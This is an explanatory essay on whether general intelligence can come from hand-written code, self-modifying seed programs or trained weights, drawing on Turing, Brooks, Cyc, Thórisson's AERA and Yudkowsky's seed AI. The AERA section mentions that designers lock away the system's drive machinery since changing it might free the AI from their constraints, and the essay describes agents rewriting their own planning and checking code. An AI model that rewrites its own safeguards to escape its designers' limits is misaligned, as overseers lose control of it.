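# Can self-modifying programs replace hand-written code in building general intelligence?

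## What the question asks: hand-written code, self-modifying programs and learned weights

Artificial intelligence researchers use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, situations and subjects, including ones that a system's designers did not foresee. They have disagreed since the first electronic computers about how to produce software with this ability. Some think the complete program would be too large for any team of programmers to write. Some think a small program could produce the rest by rewriting itself, while others think a short learning program needs only enough data. Still others object that animals start life with a great deal of structure, and that someone must specify such structure before the learning can work.

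The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) set out both sides of the dispute. His paper introduced the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected engineers to supply adequate machines and thought the main problem would be programming them. He thought a store of a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) should be enough for this game, at least against a blind opponent. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded.

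Turing's arithmetic works if the programmers work every day of the year, since 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹. At 250 working days a year, the total is 750 million. A weaker step is the assumption that programmers have to write all 10⁹ digits, which was Turing's figure for the machine's storage. In a machine that learns, much of that storage would hold what the machine had learned. His 3,000 person-years are therefore best read as the labour needed to write an adult mind that does no learning.

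Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed that programmers write a simulation of a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the infant brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't expect the first child program to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. This process resembles evolution, except that an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. In conference slides on the paper, the computer scientist Muggleton treats Turing's two proposals as separate versions of AI, one by programming and one by machine learning from scratch, and sorts later research under them.

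Turing did not commit himself on whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference. He had little evidence either way. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes Turing's attempt to teach a simple machine that began with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. People had to do the computer's work by following rules with pencil and paper, and the machine learned so slowly that Turing called the result disappointing.

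Turing pointed out that a teacher who can only reward or punish conveys at most one bit of information with each signal. Filling a store of 10⁹ binary digits that way, at one signal a second, would take almost 32 years without a break. He concluded that the pupil also needed other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

### Programs that change their own instructions

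Hand-written code consists of instructions written by human programmers. A self-modifying program changes its own instructions, including, in the strongest form, those that control how it changes. A seed program is the small hand-written program that designers hope will grow into the full self-modifying system.

Ordinary computers can run self-modifying programs because they can hold instructions in the same memory as data, which lets one instruction overwrite another. Turing discussed this in his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, about a computer he was then designing. He imagined a machine whose initial "instruction tables" (programs) could on occasion modify themselves. After a while, the instructions might have changed beyond recognition and yet still do worthwhile calculations, perhaps the original ones but much more efficiently. He thought we would have to call such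 a machine intelligent, just as we credit a pupil who adds to what the master taught. But he said that letting a machine alter its instructions only provides the mechanism for learning from experience, and that this "does not get us very far".

A program that is free to change itself still needs some way of telling good changes from bad ones. Self-modification can also be superficial. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) cites computer viruses that rewrite their own code to hide from detection software but keep the same underlying algorithm.

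A finer scale comes from Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. They count a system as self-programming if its designers supply the principles for making programs and the system settles the details while it runs, from its own experience. They then distinguish three levels by how deep the process reaches. Take a household robot that can step forward, turn, grip and let go:

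- At level one the system composes programs from a fixed set of actions. To fetch a cup, the robot strings steps, turns and a grip into a sequence that works in this particular kitchen.
- At level two it also creates new actions. The robot finds that the same eleven movements open every door in the house, and adds "open door" to its stock as a single action that later programs can use.
- At level three it also changes the rules by which it does both. The robot used to plan by trying the shortest sequences first, and it replaces that procedure with one that starts from an old plan and alters it.

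A level-three system may replace some or all of the programs its designers gave it. It still has some fixed rules, because whatever makes the changes is also a program, and Thórisson and colleagues accept that this regress stops somewhere. Turing raised the same puzzle in 1950, asking how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid only temporarily, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

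Thórisson and colleagues doubt that hand-coding can reach human-level generality, because an environment that changes in ways the programmers did not plan for will eventually break their code. But they also say that the ability to self-program, on its own, leaves a system worse off than an ordinary program because it has more ways to go wrong. Without strong principles to guide its changes, it may well reach its goal more slowly.

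Reaching level three does not imply runaway growth either. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. His example of a process that falls short is a program that optimises other programs for speed. Running it on its own source code is a small case of level three, but he suggests that the first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, and that after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

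### Learned weights and the code around them

Neural networks fit neither description neatly. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training code repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and people have great difficulty reading them. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

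Thórisson and colleagues would not call this training self-programming. They exclude machine learning in general because adjusting parameters inside a program does not compose a program out of actions. The exclusion is reasonable for the systems they discuss, such as C4.5, a learning algorithm that produces a classifier and cannot adapt to inputs outside the limits its programmer set. It fits a language model less well, because the weights determine most of what the system does and the hand-written training code can be quite short. For the question of what people must write, whether training counts as self-programming matters less than the fact that a machine produced the weights.

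A scaffold is ordinary code around a language model that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working. If the scaffold lets the model read, edit, run and test software, the combination is a coding agent. The same three levels apply to these agents. An agent works at level one when it writes a script from the commands available to it, at level two when it writes a new tool and adds it to its scaffold, and at level three when it rewrites the part of the scaffold that governs how it plans and checks its edits. It can do all of this without changing the model's weights, which produce most of the agent's reasoning.

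### Measuring the size of a program

Anyone who claims that a mind would take too much software needs a way to measure software. The usual unit is the line of code, but even lines are hard to count. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk ran four counting tools over the same copy of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) on 30 June 2026 and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million. The tool with the lowest total, cloc, skipped a type of file that describes hardware. The highest total came from counting every line of every file, including documentation and images. Only about 32.4 million of the lines were code, and most of the others were comments or blank. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) nevertheless reported 43 million lines of code and attributed the figure to cloc.

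Web browsers have grown to be about as large as the kernel. Open Hub's *Managed Projects* listed Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, at 38.7 million lines of code in June 2026. A separate Open Hub breakdown of Chromium gives 36.5 million lines of code out of 47.7 million total lines.

| System | Total lines | Lines of code | Date of count | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2-rc1 | 42.6 million | 32.4 million | 30 June 2026 | sk |
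| Chromium browser | not stated | 38.7 million | June 2026 | Open Hub |
| Firefox browser | 44.7 million | 32.7 million | undated | Open Hub |

Line counts are an even worse measure of how hard a program is to write. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the Linux code consists of drivers, the parts that operate particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, according to sk, and these include long files of definitions that are mostly generated data. So even Linux, a standard example of a large hand-written system, contains a lot of material that was generated automatically.

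One of the tools that sk used also estimates complexity, which is roughly the number of points at which a program can branch. C header files, which mostly hold declarations and definitions, make up 26% of the kernel's lines of code but 2.5% of its complexity. The hardware-description files that cloc missed contain 1.7 million lines of code and 36 branch points. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) noted that the kernel's line count doubled between 2015 and early 2025. Most of the growth came from support for more devices, so it would be odd to say that the kernel had become twice as difficult. Progress can also reduce the line count, as when Linux 7.1 dropped more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code.

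The kernel files that sk measured take up 1.6 gigabytes, or about 12.8 × 10⁹ binary digits, roughly thirteen times the store Turing had in mind. The comparison is rough, because source text with its comments takes up much more space than the machine digits he was counting. Using a standard cost formula, the same tool estimates that rebuilding the kernel would take 595 people 220 months, or about 10,900 person-years, compared with Turing's 3,000. The formula relies on line counts and so has their faults, but the estimate is enough to show that a project of the size he wanted to avoid is no longer out of the question. It doesn't show that people could write a *mind* of that size, because they know what a driver has to do but not what the parts of a mind have to do.

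A third measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to specify something to a given interpreter. The first million digits of pi fill about a megabyte as text, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so their description length is small. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die have no such short program. Description length also depends on the interpreter, since a program that is short in a language with a rich library becomes long on a machine that lacks the library. A genome's description length likewise depends on the cell that reads it.

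Description length comes closest to what the dispute is about because it excludes padding and repetition, but it does not measure how hard something is to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits in 32 bytes, yet guessing it takes about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average.

### What finding costs

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion. The evaluator is the test or score used to decide whether to keep a change. His example of a search was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try.

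That search is quick because there are few candidates and each can be checked with a moment's arithmetic. When the candidates are programs, their number doubles with each added bit of length, and testing a single child program might mean giving it a whole education. The total work is the number of candidates tried multiplied by the work of testing each. A searcher who knows where to look can try fewer candidates, as Turing's experimenter does when he traces a weakness to its cause, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere, whether from programmers, data or an earlier search such as evolution.

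The question is which parts of a general intelligence people must write and which parts a machine can find, either as instructions or as weights. It also includes how much computation and data the machine needs to find those parts, and how much work it takes to build an evaluator that keeps the right changes.

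## The case that software is too hard to build at the size a mind needs

In 2000, computers were getting faster so quickly that some technologists expected them to match the human brain by about 2020. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had pioneered virtual reality, thought these technologists had overlooked the software. Lanier (2000) argued in *One Half a Manifesto* that if computers are going to design their own successors, someone has to write the first program clever enough to begin, and "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software".

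Lanier thought software was, if anything, getting worse. Around 1990 he had a laptop with a program that indexed his files so that he could search their contents, and the indexing took about an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop and had to leave the same job running overnight. He gave several reasons:

- Many algorithms need more than twice the time when the amount of data doubles.
- Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so data queued up.
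- Large programs fill up with legacy code, meaning old code that is hard to remove because so much else depends on it.
- Programmers in a hurry seldom spend time making the next programmer's job easier.

His word for the result was "brittleness". Software breaks before it bends, so a small mistake can stop a whole program.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of the people Lanier was criticising, had a good answer to the charge of decline. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He wrote that programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more functions, which use up the extra speed. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training, while in 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words that needed five minutes. A 2010 report by the US president's science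 advisers provides stronger evidence. It describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

Software does improve, sometimes faster than hardware. But a planning problem has an exact definition, and anyone can check the answer. Lanier's better question was whether software is unwieldy because programmers make mistakes or because of something in its nature. If the cause is in its nature, better programmers and tools will help only to a limited extent.

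In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties, such as having to write in machine code or wait hours to see whether a program runs, come from the tools of the day. Essential difficulties come from deciding exactly what the program must do and how its parts fit together. A payroll program, for example, has to follow every exception in the tax law, however good the programming language is.

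Brooks calculated that if accidental difficulties take up half of a programmer's time, removing all of them only doubles the output. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks thought that earlier inventions had already brought the share well below that. He therefore predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Essential difficulties probably take up an even larger share of the work in building a mind than in writing payroll software, because nobody knows how to specify a mind's parts.

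### Why effort grows faster than size

A program of 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and a program of 100 parts has 4,950. Testing gets harder even faster, since twenty on-off settings allow about a million combinations and nobody can try them all. Programmers also have to coordinate. Five can keep each other informed through 10 one-to-one conversations, but fifty would need 1,225. Programmers limit this growth by dividing a system into modules that interact only in a few agreed ways, so the effort of building real software doesn't rise with the square of its size.

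In 1981 Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, published the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), which estimates how the effort of building software grows with its size. In its basic form, the effort in person-months is a × (KLOC)^b, where KLOC is thousands of lines of code and a and b are constants that depend on the type of project. For complex systems that have to work within tight constraints, such as air traffic control, Boehm set a to 3.6 and b to 1.20. One million lines then take 3.6 × 1,000^1.20, or about 14,300 person-months, which is about 1,200 person-years. One hundred million lines take 3.6 million person-months, or 300,000 person-years, which is about 250 times the effort for 100 times the code.

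Estimates of the effort needed depend heavily on the constants chosen. One of sk's counting tools gave an estimate of 10,900 person-years for the Linux kernel, which matches the result from Boehm's constants for small teams doing familiar work (2.4 and 1.05). With his constants for complex systems, the estimate for the same kernel is seven times as high.

| Size of program | Familiar work, person-years | Complex system, person-years |
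|---|---|---|
| 1 million lines | 280 | 1,200 |
| 32.4 million lines (the Linux kernel) | 10,900 | 78,000 |
| 100 million lines | 36,000 | 300,000 |

Extrapolating the model to 100 million lines is risky. Boehm fitted it to 63 projects from the 1960s and 1970s, most with fewer than 100,000 lines. Even on those projects, the basic formula came within a factor of two of the true effort only about 60% of the time. A later version of the model lets the exponent vary from 0.91 to about 1.23, depending on things like how well the team works together and how familiar the task is. With an exponent of 0.91, a hundred times the code would take only 66 times the effort, so effort tends to grow faster than size but doesn't always.

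The formula's estimate is also less daunting than it looks. A hundred separate programs of a million lines each would take 120,000 person-years, so joining them into one system multiplies the effort by 2.5. Boehm's companion formula for schedules spreads the 300,000 person-years over 26 years, with an average staff of about 11,500, which is fewer programmers than several companies employ.

Tools also improve. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. He based this on his recollection of his own teams, where three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. His estimate is consistent with Brooks, since it amounts to a little more than a threefold gain per decade from all causes together. If that rate held, 300,000 person-years of work would shrink in about forty years to 3,000, which was also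 Turing's estimate for an adult mind.

Cost alone is therefore a weak argument against writing a mind by hand, though these figures apply only if the programmers know what to write.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast that the "singularity", a point at which ever smarter machines surpass all human capabilities, would come in about 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that running existing software on faster machines isn't enough, because smarter software first requires a scientific understanding of how human cognition works, and researchers had barely begun to develop one. To keep to a timeline like Kurzweil's, they wrote, scientists would need a massive acceleration in their understanding of "every facet of the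 human brain".

They expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they tend to find the next level down more complicated than the one they have just explained. They need more specialised knowledge for each step, and their theories have to grow to cover new exceptions. Computing power can grow exponentially for decades while this kind of understanding advances unevenly. Lanier had made a similar complaint in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), denying that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

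AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, set out the argument as a list of steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). On this argument, the software for human-level AI has to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the first was too slow. They thought the second needs good models of how the brain's parts behave, which scientists mostly lack, and that AI research was far from the third and subject to the same slowdown. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without one, the argument can't establish a date. I think this objection is right, and it counts equally against anyone who was confident that the work *would* be done by 2045.

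A machine more intelligent than its designers might overcome this difficulty by doing the research itself. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubted that this would go far. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of the improvement sought. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further 19%, and the series would level off at twice the first machine's intelligence.

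The result of this calculation depends on the exponent. If difficulty rises with the power k of the improvement, the successive gains multiply to 2^(1/(k−1)), which is 2 when k is 2. With COCOMO's exponent of 1.20, the series levels off at a factor of 32, and with an exponent of 1 it never levels off. None of these exponents comes from measuring how hard it is to design an intelligence, so Naam's example shows that runaway growth isn't guaranteed but gives little evidence of where the limit is.

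### Cyc

The longest attempt to write down a mind's knowledge by hand began in 1984, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The expert systems of the time, programs that applied rules gathered from specialists, gave absurd answers to questions outside their subject. Lenat blamed their lack of common sense. Nothing in a medical program stated that people die only once or that a mother is older than her child. He proposed writing such facts down once, in formal logic, so that every later program could use them. He planned for about ten years of work, after which Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

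Cyc could draw conclusions that no keyword search would find. In one demonstration, a user asked for pictures of a happy person, and Cyc returned one captioned "a man watching his daughter learn to walk". It had rules to the effect that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when those they love achieve something.

Lenat's team soon ran into the problem of interacting parts that Brooks had described. For example, a logical system contradicts itself if it accepts without qualification both that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. The team therefore had to divide the knowledge into thousands of contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent. A general method for drawing logical conclusions was also too slow with millions of statements, so the team wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules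 to handle common kinds of question.

Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and led it until he died in 2023. By then his staff had put in roughly 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of Turing's estimate, and the system held about 30 million assertions. Cycorp had found paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped medical researchers find patients who met the conditions for a study. But Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading, and Cycorp withdrew the free public version in 2017. After Lenat's death, the company continued to sell specialised applications.

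Allen had paid for a smaller experiment of the same kind. In the early 2000s his company Vulcan hired three teams, one of them from Cycorp, to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The encoding cost around $10,000 a page, and the teams' programs answered unfamiliar exam questions well enough for a modest pass.

Cyc's staff, with some help from imported databases, added thirty million assertions in 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 per person per year. That rate doesn't quite support the conclusion that common sense is too big to write down. But the staff couldn't tell how much was missing, or whether another million assertions would bring Cyc closer to general intelligence. In the terms of the previous section, they had no good evaluator. One project with one design can't settle whether all hand-built minds must fail, but Cyc fits the argument of Allen and Greaves better than Lanier's,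 because its builders had decades to write rules and still didn't know what a complete set would look like.

### Whether anyone has to understand the software

Lanier, Allen and Greaves all assume that people must understand a mind's software in order to produce it. Brooks had already pointed to an exception in *No Silver Bullet*, where he called the brain intricate beyond mapping and wrote that its secret is that it is "grown, not built". He was only advising programmers to get a small system running and then add to it piece by piece. But evolution produced brains without anyone understanding them, so the assumption can't be true of every process that makes minds, though it might be true of every process that is practical for human engineers.

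Kurzweil disputed part of the premise in his 2001 reply to Lanier. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers use methods that organise themselves in response to data, such as neural networks. He observed that these methods often produce subtle behaviour their designers could not have predicted, and that they let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules. He rejected programming intelligence "link by link", as Cyc does. This is his best point against Lanier, because nearly all of Lanier's examples of bad software were programs that people had written line by line.

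Kurzweil also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple, since the genome that specifies it is smaller than a word processor. According to *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010), he was replying to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. For one trillion lines, Boehm's formula for complex systems gives about 19 billion person-years of work.

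Kurzweil, however, expected the software of intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and in his reply he predicted that the software would arrive around 2030. Like Allen and Greaves, he assumed that understanding must come first, and he disagreed with them only about how fast it would come. They have been closer to the truth so far, since neuroscientists are nowhere near a complete set of such models five years before Kurzweil's deadline.

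Kurzweil's direct reply to them, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), added less. He complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the book whose title Allen was mocking, and had cited only a 2001 essay. The complaint may be fair, but it doesn't show that neuroscience will speed up.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the premise that people must understand a brain in the abstract before copying it. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves had argued by analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything works together. Hanson answered that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's body would fly, whether or not its makers understood aerodynamics. Engineers built aeroplanes from abstract principles because those principles were easier to find than a detailed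 simulation was to make. Lincoln Cannon likewise wrote in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

Hanson's logic is sound, but Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated it. They accepted that one might copy a brain and said that a copy would need good models of the parts. So the two sides disagree about how good those models must be. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a reply to a different critic, Hanson argued that a copy needs only a decent model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Brain cells exist to process signals, so they should have a much simpler description at that level. Weather has no such shortcut because nothing shaped it to process signals.

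Naam argued that the simple description may leave something out. The brain simulations he discussed omitted the receptors on which many drugs act, the glial cells (which outnumber neurons in his account and seem to matter for thinking), and the electric fields through which neurons can influence neighbours they aren't connected to. He allowed that these omissions might not matter, much as engineers can simulate a bridge without simulating its molecules. Hanson shows that a theory of cognition is not strictly necessary, but not that copying a brain would be quicker than developing such a theory.

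Language models have since weakened the premise more than either reply did. Their developers trained them without a theory of human cognition. This is close to AI Impacts' third route, building something equivalent from scratch, where Allen and Greaves also expected the complexity brake to apply. People who doubt that language models are on the way to general intelligence can still defend a narrower version of the brake, but not the claim that engineers have to understand a capability before they can produce it, since language models translate and write working code by methods that nobody specified.

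Lanier objected to the idea that software could escape this problem by modifying itself. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network running on Linux that would grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every example he knew, a layer of a system that can change fast can't change very much. Germs adapt to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like every other quickly written applet.

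Training can change a neural network's weights enough in weeks to take it from random output to fluent French. The training code, the network's basic design and the operating system change more slowly, and usually stay fixed during training. A self-modifying program in the strongest sense would have to change these slower layers as well, and keep working while it did so.

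## The case for programs that build themselves from a small seed

Lanier doubted that a program could rewrite its own deeper layers and keep working. Kristinn Thórisson, an Icelandic AI researcher, concluded that a program would have to do this to become generally intelligent. He had spent nearly two decades joining separate pieces of AI software into larger systems and had developed a method for doing it. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he recalled trying to extend that method until he decided that it and every other method of its kind were "grossly insufficient".

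Thórisson (2009), in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, called the usual way of working "constructionist", because developers assemble each system by hand, like builders on a site. He called his alternative "constructivist", a nod to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own knowledge. Developers of a constructivist system write only a seed, and the system produces most of the rest. His argument runs as follows:

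1. A mind is a large system whose many different parts depend heavily on one another. Attention and learning, for example, affect nearly everything else a mind does, so developers can't build them as separate boxes and attach them at the end.
2. Programmers working by hand produce systems that are small by comparison, and rigid. Each module expects data in particular formats, and the links between modules stay much as the programmers left them, so the system can't reorganise itself as it learns.
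3. Better methods of hand-building let a team manage larger systems, but the gain is at best linear, and a mind needs something vastly larger and more complex.
4. A generally intelligent system must therefore generate its own code and largely manage the growth of its own architecture.

Thórisson's evidence came from systems he and his collaborators had built. One gave Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO the vision, speech and gestures to play board games with children. Another was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interrupting them or leaving awkward pauses. Some of the group's systems had over 80 modules. Most modules were a few pages of C++, though a system often had two or three with thousands of lines.

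These systems were flexible by the standards of the time, because the software connecting the modules could redirect information while the system was running. But removing any one module broke the whole system, and no module could change its own inputs and outputs much beyond what its programmer had foreseen. Some modules, such as the speech recognisers, came from other companies, and the group couldn't look inside them.

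After using his method for a decade, Thórisson believed it could scale to systems with millions of lines of code. But as the systems grew, bugs got worse, and so did what he called interaction problems, where modules that seldom communicate do so in patterns the developers struggle to understand. He wrote that these problems grow exponentially with the size of the system.

Thórisson was speaking from experience, but he gave no figures for how effort grew with size, and he admitted that readers might think two systems too few to generalise from. His claim about linear gains is at least plausible, since in Boehm's formula for complex systems, ten times the effort produces about seven times as much code. The conclusion is less secure. Thórisson himself treated as a hypothesis the claim that neither hand-building nor any future extension of it can produce general intelligence. Even if that is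 true, programs that write their own code aren't the only alternative, because training can produce weights that nobody wrote.

A self-building system also faces the problem that the programmers couldn't solve. If each part of a mind depends on many others, a machine that changes one part has to work out how the change will affect the rest. Thórisson's answer was to make the parts tiny, because larger components take more intelligence to understand and a young system has very little. If its components are thousands of lines long, it may never become able to rewrite them.

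He therefore proposed systems of hundreds of thousands of components, each no bigger than a small C++ function and doing one of a few basic jobs. He called this "peewee-size" granularity. The one precedent he knew of was Loki, a system that ran on his colleague Eric Nivel's software during live theatre performances in Paris in 2005. Loki showed that ordinary computers could run such a design, but also that researchers had a lot to learn about building and debugging one. Thórisson said he couldn't tell whether the components had to be so small.

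### AERA

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) described a system they had built on this plan, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA). "Autocatalytic" means that the system's components produce further components, and "reflective" means that the system can inspect its own operation.

The seed for the first experiment contained four commands: move hand, grab, release and point at. It also contained small rules describing what each command does (for example, grabbing an object links it to the hand) and a few categories for sorting input, such as an object's type and colour. Finally, it gave the system goals, which the researchers called drives, including one to please the interviewer. A computer can't observe pleasure directly, so the programmers wrote a rule that counted this drive as satisfied when the interviewer said "thank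 you" or asked a new question.

AERA's components are small rules called models, each of which links two patterns as cause and effect. When AERA observes the first pattern, it predicts the second. When the second pattern is a goal, AERA makes the first a sub-goal. AERA can therefore use the same model to predict and to plan, and it can chain models together. For example, to earn a "thank you", it might need the cube to be in a certain place, so it must first grab the cube, and to do that it must move its hand.

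AERA tries to form new models when something surprises it, either because a goal succeeds unexpectedly or because a prediction fails. It goes back through its recent inputs, discards those that its existing models have already used, and turns the remaining ones into candidate causes. It assumes that whatever came before an event may have caused it. Many of these guesses will be wrong, so AERA scores every model by its record:

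reliability = correct predictions / (total predictions + 1)

AERA scores each model by dividing its number of correct predictions by its number of attempts plus 1. A model that was right in its only attempt scores 0.5, while one that was right 90 times in 100 scores 0.89. The added 1 keeps a new model with one lucky success from outranking a model with a long record. AERA stops using models whose scores fall below a threshold and eventually deletes them.

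AERA also generalises. In an example from Nivel and colleagues, a system has to find a bus to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19 get it there, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 don't. The successful buses differ only in their licence plates, so the system adds a broader rule in which the plate can be anything. It also generalises from the failures, forming a rule that yellow buses don't go to the university, with line 19 as an exception. The narrow rules about particular plates stay in memory and compete with the broad ones until the system removes them for a poor record or lack of use.

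With thousands of models, AERA can't follow every line of reasoning, so it ranks possible steps by their urgency, the reliability of the models behind them, and their value for its current goals. Better models improve this ranking, which directs AERA's attention to more relevant events, from which it can learn still better models. The researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. They describe it as "bounded" partly because AERA can't rewrite the machinery that manages its drives. That machinery is off limits because changing it might free AERA from its designers' constraints.

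The demonstration program, S1, watched two people talk in a simulated videoconference. Sensors tracked their head and arm movements, and each person saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. S1 then had to take either person's role. In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres, and S1 had several minutes of interaction to learn from. In the second, the interviewer got the other person to talk about recycling and the objects on the table. Nivel and colleagues reported that S1 learned to hold these conversations by watching, and that its performance did not differ in any important way from that of the human participants.

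That is a real achievement for a program with so little built-in knowledge of conversation, because S1 had to learn when to speak, what to say and how to coordinate speech with gestures. But the task was narrow. Speech recognition came from a Microsoft product, and in the second experiment a filter let through only 100 different words. The models could contain only linear formulas. Although AERA could in principle build models of its own operation and use them to control itself, S1 didn't use this ability. A learning procedure written by the programmers produced the new models, and the demonstration gave no evidence that AERA could improve that procedure.

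*Bounded seed-AGI* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014), a conference paper, presented the same prototype. In the interview with MIRI, Thórisson called AERA a "proto-architecture" and said that his team had found it easy to add a form of curiosity. He also described its results as "far beyond state of the art in machine learning", which is a strong claim to base on conversations with a 100-word vocabulary. His group has continued to develop AERA and has released it as open-source software. Systems built around language models have since learned to hold spoken conversations on almost any subject, but a language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas S1 learned its simpler task from minutes of observation.

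### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The phrase "seed AI" is older than AERA. Eliezer Yudkowsky was using it in his online writings by early 2000, some months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), where he went on to work. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

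He compared such a system with human culture. Knowledge has accumulated faster and faster because what people already know helps them to learn more, but the human brain, which does the learning, has hardly changed since our species appeared. Similarly, evolution accumulates genes while the process of selection stays the same. But a seed AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. For example, if it found a faster way to search its memory, it could use that while redesigning its planning, and better planning might lead it to a still better memory search.

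Yudkowsky cautioned that if the AI can improve only a few small components, each improvement leads to little or no further improvement, and human programmers still do nearly all the work. He thought progress might be slower than exponential early on, when the AI was still weak, and possibly faster than exponential later.

Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect an AI to be good at programming in particular. People have eyes and a visual cortex for seeing objects, but no sense for code, so he compared a programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. Designers could give an AI a sense for code. The AI would also never get bored. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, already have this advantage, and make thousands of tiny optimisations that no human would bother with. An AI might work just as tirelessly on larger design questions, and might surpass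 people at programming before it matched them at everything else.

Yudkowsky also argued that if people can build an AI as capable as a person, it would be odd if that AI could never learn to improve its own code, since people would already have done so. This seems right, but a single AI with human ability would add only one programmer to a project that had probably needed many. To speed the project up much, it would have to work faster than people or run as many copies.

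All of this assumes that the AI already has some intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and most of his paper concerns what people must design first. He criticised AI researchers for "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as an equation explains motion. He thought a mind was more like a body, with specialised organs that depend on each other. An AI's designers would have to work out five levels of organisation: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The first version could be crude, but it would need all the necessary parts.

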